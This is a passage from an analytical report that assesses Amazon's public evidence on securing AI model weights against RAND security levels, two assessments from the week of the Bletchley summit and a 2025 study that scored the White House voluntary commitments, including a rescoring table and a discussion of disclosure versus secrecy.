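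In AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* (2026), its security chief, Amy Herzog, wrote that Mantle had launched with "industry-leading privacy and protection for model weights", but she gave no details. The post was about the return of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 models to Bedrock, so she probably had other developers' closed models in mind. The claim means little for some other models on Mantle, such as the six in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026), because anyone can download their weights.

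Amazon said nothing specific in 2023 about protecting other companies' weights. Mantle improves the public evidence on that subject, but it does not raise the placement of Amazon's own models. Neither post mentions Nova, and even if Nova runs on Mantle, the protection covers only the copies used to serve customers. RAND's benchmarks also cover training and research, where staff need more flexible access to the weights.

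### Whether the comparison is fair

A placement below SL3 does not show that Amazon broke a promise. Amazon wrote its answer before RAND's final report came out, and RAND says its benchmarks are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. RAND also leaves open how much security a given model needs. If Amazon was right that Titan added no safety risk, SL2 may have been enough for it.

The comparison is still useful. The measures at SL1 and SL2 were mostly ordinary good practice by 2023, and Amazon described many of them itself. SL3 is also closely linked to Amazon's White House commitment, which included safeguards against insider threats. RAND leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model and calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company that could show only SL2 protection would struggle to prove it had met this part of the commitment for a model in scope. It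 would not need to follow RAND's list, but it would need some protection against insiders.

RAND's more recent work suggests that SL2 is not unusual for a leading developer. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the five levels to cover research know-how rather than weights. They wrote that the measures at the lower levels match good practice that most frontier developers "might already be implementing". They thought a company could probably reach the third level while keeping a recognisable corporate structure, whereas the top two would reshape how an organisation works and might require government help. Weights are easier to contain than know-how, so SL3 for weights is probably within reach of a company with Amazon's resources.

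## Reading the scorecards

Two outside assessments graded Amazon's answer in the week of the Bletchley summit, and a third, in 2025, graded how well Amazon had kept its White House commitments. All three covered the same six large developers, and Amazon came fifth or joint fifth each time.

The assessors disagreed more about Amazon's security, mostly over what counts as evidence. One group praised its data centres, and another assessor doubted that Anthropic's or OpenAI's security was as impressive. The 2025 study, however, gave Amazon one point out of three for protecting model weights.

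### Two assessments from the week of the summit

*Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, the review by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues from the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge, compared the companies' answers with the UK list within days of their publication. Fifteen researchers, with backgrounds ranging from AI regulation to forecasting, gave each company 2 points for meeting a practice, 1 for maybe meeting it and 0 for failing it. At least two people checked each score. With 42 practices, the maximum was 84 points.

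Amazon scored 58%, or about 49 points, an E on the reviewers' scale. Anthropic led with 82%, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft with 75% each and OpenAI with 74%. Meta came last with 48%. The reviewers found Amazon's answer short and less detailed than the others. Amazon lost points on model reporting and information sharing, partly because it had not committed to third-party audits.

The total is almost useless for judging how Amazon protects weights. Only one of the 42 practices mentions them, and it accounts for 2 of the 84 points. Security as a whole accounts for 16. Amazon could have reached its total with all 16 security points and about 49% of the other points, or with half the security points and about 60% of the others. Neither percentage would be surprising for a company that wrote a short answer. The scale also favored general answers, since a company that "maybe" met every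 practice would have scored 50%.

The reviewers called Microsoft's security controls excellent but wanted a stronger commitment to securing weights, for example through multi-party authorisation, which requires more than one person to approve access. The same criticism applies to Amazon, which described a second-person check for code but not for reading weights.

The second assessment came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, Nate Soares ranked the six policies after skimming them. He put Amazon fifth, far behind Microsoft and far ahead of Meta. Matthew Gray, who had read the policies more closely, also put Amazon fifth but thought its policy was only modestly worse than Microsoft's.

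Soares was mainly judging how seriously each company took the danger of smarter-than-human AI, so a company with superb security could still rank low. He would have given all six an F, because he thinks any technical progress towards such systems carries an unacceptable risk. He supported the British request on securing weights, but wanted it to state explicitly that companies cannot keep publishing weights indefinitely. By his standard, Amazon's release of Ergo's weights in December 2026 would count against the company, although the White House commitment covers only unreleased weights.

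Gray treated security and safe deployment as different skills and thought different companies were credible on each. He wrote that Amazon took security seriously and had given detailed answers based on things it had already done. He doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had security as impressive as "Amazon-the-company", but said he did not know the standards of Amazon's AI development teams.

That reservation matters because strong security between AWS customers does little to restrain Amazon's own model teams. Gray also doubted that anyone could learn much by comparing written answers. One company offered up to $15,000 for reports of security flaws and another up to $20,000. He asked whether the difference mattered, and whether a company that gave no figure paid more or less. He thought a proper evaluation would have to look at track records.

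### How the 2025 study scored Amazon

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used evidence from well beyond the Bletchley answers. They turned the eight commitments into 30 indicators, yes-or-no tests based on the original wording, and applied them to all 16 companies that had signed. Two authors independently made each of the 480 judgements, giving a source and a quotation to justify it. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team discussed the rest.

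A company passed an indicator only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it met the test. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. A fail therefore means that the assessors found no adequate public evidence, and the company may still have had the control.

Amazon passed 20 of the 30 indicators, or 67%, the same as Meta. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft scored between 73% and 83%. Weight security had little effect on these totals because it accounts for only three indicators. Some of the other points were easy to earn. For example, Amazon got one for watermarking audio because its Nova models did not produce audio.

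The three weight-security indicators correspond to three of the four duties in the White House commitment. None tests whether a company treats weights as core intellectual property, which is the one duty that Amazon's Bletchley statement did not address at all. Amazon's results were as follows:

- **Cybersecurity practices: pass.** The authors wrote that Amazon describes its security practices for model weights on AWS. They cited an AWS post from April 2024, the one that explained how the Nitro system protects AI workloads.
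- **Insider threat detection: fail.** They found no evidence specific to Nova.
- **Limiting access: fail.** They found nothing to show that Amazon restricts access to the staff it needs for training its models.

The authors judged each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024, which for Amazon was Nova. This was reasonable, because Titan was outside the scope of the July 2023 commitments. When more companies signed that September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Nova almost certainly meets the September test, though it is unclear whether the new wording applies to Amazon, which signed in July. But Amazon launched Nova in December 2024, so it had less than a month before the deadline to publish anything about insider threats to the model.

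### Why the study has two averages

Wang and colleagues give the average score for weight security as 17% in some places and 23% in others. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, a data analytics company that signed the commitments but, as far as the authors knew, did not develop frontier models.

Five other companies scored above zero. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each passed two of the three indicators, and Amazon and Google each passed one. As fractions, these scores add up to 8/3. If Palantir gets zero, the average across the 16 companies is 16.7%. If Palantir gets full marks by default, because it had no frontier weights to protect, the sum rises to 11/3 and the average to 22.9%.

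Wang and colleagues seem to have changed Palantir's score without updating all of the text. In the longer version of the paper, Palantir gets full marks in the detailed tables, but the abstract and the discussion of results still list it among eleven companies with zero. Its overall score appears as both 37% and 47%, a difference of exactly three indicators. The conference version, published in October 2025, gives 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results, which also state that no company received full marks.

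It would be better to leave Palantir out of the average because it has nothing to guard. The remaining 15 companies average 17.8%. Amazon's 33% is above the average on any of these methods, but that means little because ten of those 15 companies scored zero.

### Rescoring Amazon with the Bletchley statement

The authors do not cite the Bletchley statement for any of Amazon's 30 indicators. This looks like an oversight, and they acknowledge that their sources are not exhaustive because companies often bury or withdraw documents. The statement's age is no reason to exclude it. Their automated search was for material from the beginning of 2023 onwards, and they used other companies' Bletchley answers. Microsoft received both of its weight-security points for its answer, although it wrote that answer more than a year before the end of 2024 and the authors were scoring a later model, Phi-4.

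How much the statement helps Amazon depends on how closely evidence has to relate to weights, and the written criteria are strict. For cybersecurity, the controls must protect the weights in particular, so good general cloud security is not enough. For access, rules about data or code do not count.

The scorers applied the access rule strictly to Cohere, a Canadian developer. Cohere had written that only authorised employees who needed it for their role could reach its cloud infrastructure and "other sensitive tools". The scorers did not give Cohere the point because securing infrastructure "is not equivalent to securing access to model weights". If that is right, Amazon's least-privilege and need-to-know rules should not earn the point either, because Amazon also stated them for its systems in general.

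But the authors were more lenient with Google. They gave it the point for access because it limits access to necessary personnel for business purposes, citing a document about how Google protects its production services. Their explanation does not mention weights. It is hard to see why Google should pass on this evidence if Cohere fails. Google's document may connect the rule to its models more clearly than the authors' one-line summary does, but a reader cannot tell from the study.

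Amazon's one pass has a similar problem. The authors failed IBM and Nvidia on cybersecurity because the companies sold relevant security services to clients without clearly disclosing that they used them for their own models. The AWS post is also mainly about protecting what customers run on AWS, so by the same standard Amazon could lose the point. The Bletchley statement is better evidence for a pass because Amazon mentions Titan's weights there, but a strict scorer could also reject it as too general.

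The statement could earn Amazon a new point on insider threats. Amazon describes monitoring tools and a team of investigators, but for AWS as a whole. The authors explained the fail by saying they found nothing specific to Nova, but their written criterion accepts a programme that relates to a company's "models or AI services". Bedrock is an AI service and part of AWS, so a scorer who followed the criterion as written could reasonably give Amazon the point.

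Google would then deserve the point too. Google DeepMind's Bletchley answer, as quoted by MIRI, described round-the-clock monitoring of all Google products, services and infrastructure, with a dedicated team for insider threats. It also said that the company's models were stored on that infrastructure, which connects the insider threat programme to the models more directly than anything Amazon wrote. The study failed Google for giving no clear indication that its insider threat detection covered Gemini. If Amazon and Google each gained a point and Palantir scored zero, the average for all 16 companies would rise from 17% to 21%.

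The table shows Amazon's score under five standards of evidence.

| Standard of evidence | Cybersecurity practices | Insider threat detection | Limiting access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: only a specific measure for Amazon's own weights counts | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0 of 3 |
| The study as published | Pass | Fail | Fail | 1 of 3 |
| Bletchley statement added, with an AWS-wide insider programme accepted | Pass | Pass | Fail | 2 of 3 |
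| Bletchley statement added, with any general control that covers weights accepted | Pass | Pass | Pass | 3 of 3 |
| Amazon's 2025 framework added, after the study's deadline | Pass | Pass | Probably pass | Probably 3 of 3 |

Amazon's overall score would range from 63% to 73%, so the choice of standard matters far more for weight security than for the total.

Two out of three is the fairest score for the evidence available at the end of 2024. Under the White House text, a company should have an insider threat programme consistent with the protection it gives its most valuable secrets. This suggests extending a company-wide programme to weights, so failing a company for having one would be odd. The duty to limit access, however, is explicitly about weights, and Amazon had published nothing by then about who could read them. A general rule of least privilege does not show who can, so Cohere's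 fail seems right and Google's pass too generous.

I would put less confidence in the insider point than in the cybersecurity one.

 The White House asked for a "robust" programme, and a yes-or-no test can establish only that Amazon has one.

The permission groups and audits in Amazon's 2025 framework would probably satisfy the study's criterion on access. Full marks would not contradict Amazon's placement at RAND's second level, because the indicators test only whether a control exists, not which attackers it would stop.

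### Does secrecy excuse a low score?

Wang and colleagues acknowledge the objection that public documents are an incomplete basis for scoring security. Only one of the eight White House commitments, on public reporting, requires companies to publish anything, so a company could fully meet the commitment on weights without saying so. It may have good reason not to, since a detailed account of its defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness about weight security could undermine it.

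They reply that companies could probably disclose more without weakening their security. For each of the three indicators, at least one company passed, so they think the others could publish as much. On insider threats, only Anthropic passed, apart from Palantir's default pass. Anthropic earned the point because its published policy indicated that it had an insider risk programme. This is a narrow precedent, but it is enough for the disclosure the indicators require. A thief gains little from learning that a company watches for insider threats, since any competent thief would already assume it.

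The objection is stronger for operational details. If Amazon revealed how large a transfer has to be to trigger an alarm, a thief could copy the weights in smaller pieces. If it named the staff with access, a foreign intelligence service would know whom to bribe. The number of people with access is a harder case, because an attacker could learn from a small number that there are few targets, but not who they are. Amazon could give a rough upper limit, such as "fewer than 100", at little risk.

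The general wording of the British question is a more likely reason than secrecy for what Amazon left out in 2023. Secrecy is also a poor explanation because Amazon's long account of data centre entry procedures would interest an intruder more than a sentence confirming that it encrypts weights, and in 2025 the company published its encryption and login requirements for model data.

Even if Amazon disclosed more, readers would still have to take its word. Soares argued in 2023 that companies' behaviour matters more than their written answers, and proposed panels of independent actuaries to assess the risks the companies create. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments include a way for the public to check them, such as a transparency report six months after a company signs. A public report works well for confirming that a control exists, but less well for showing that it would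 stop a thief, because the company may need to keep the proof secret.

An independent audit could deal with both problems. The auditor would see the access lists, alarm thresholds and test results in confidence, then publish which systems it had examined and whether the controls worked. Amazon accepted a similar outside review for its cloud customers when NCC Group assessed the design of Nitro. It could commission one for the systems its own engineers use to train and store Nova.
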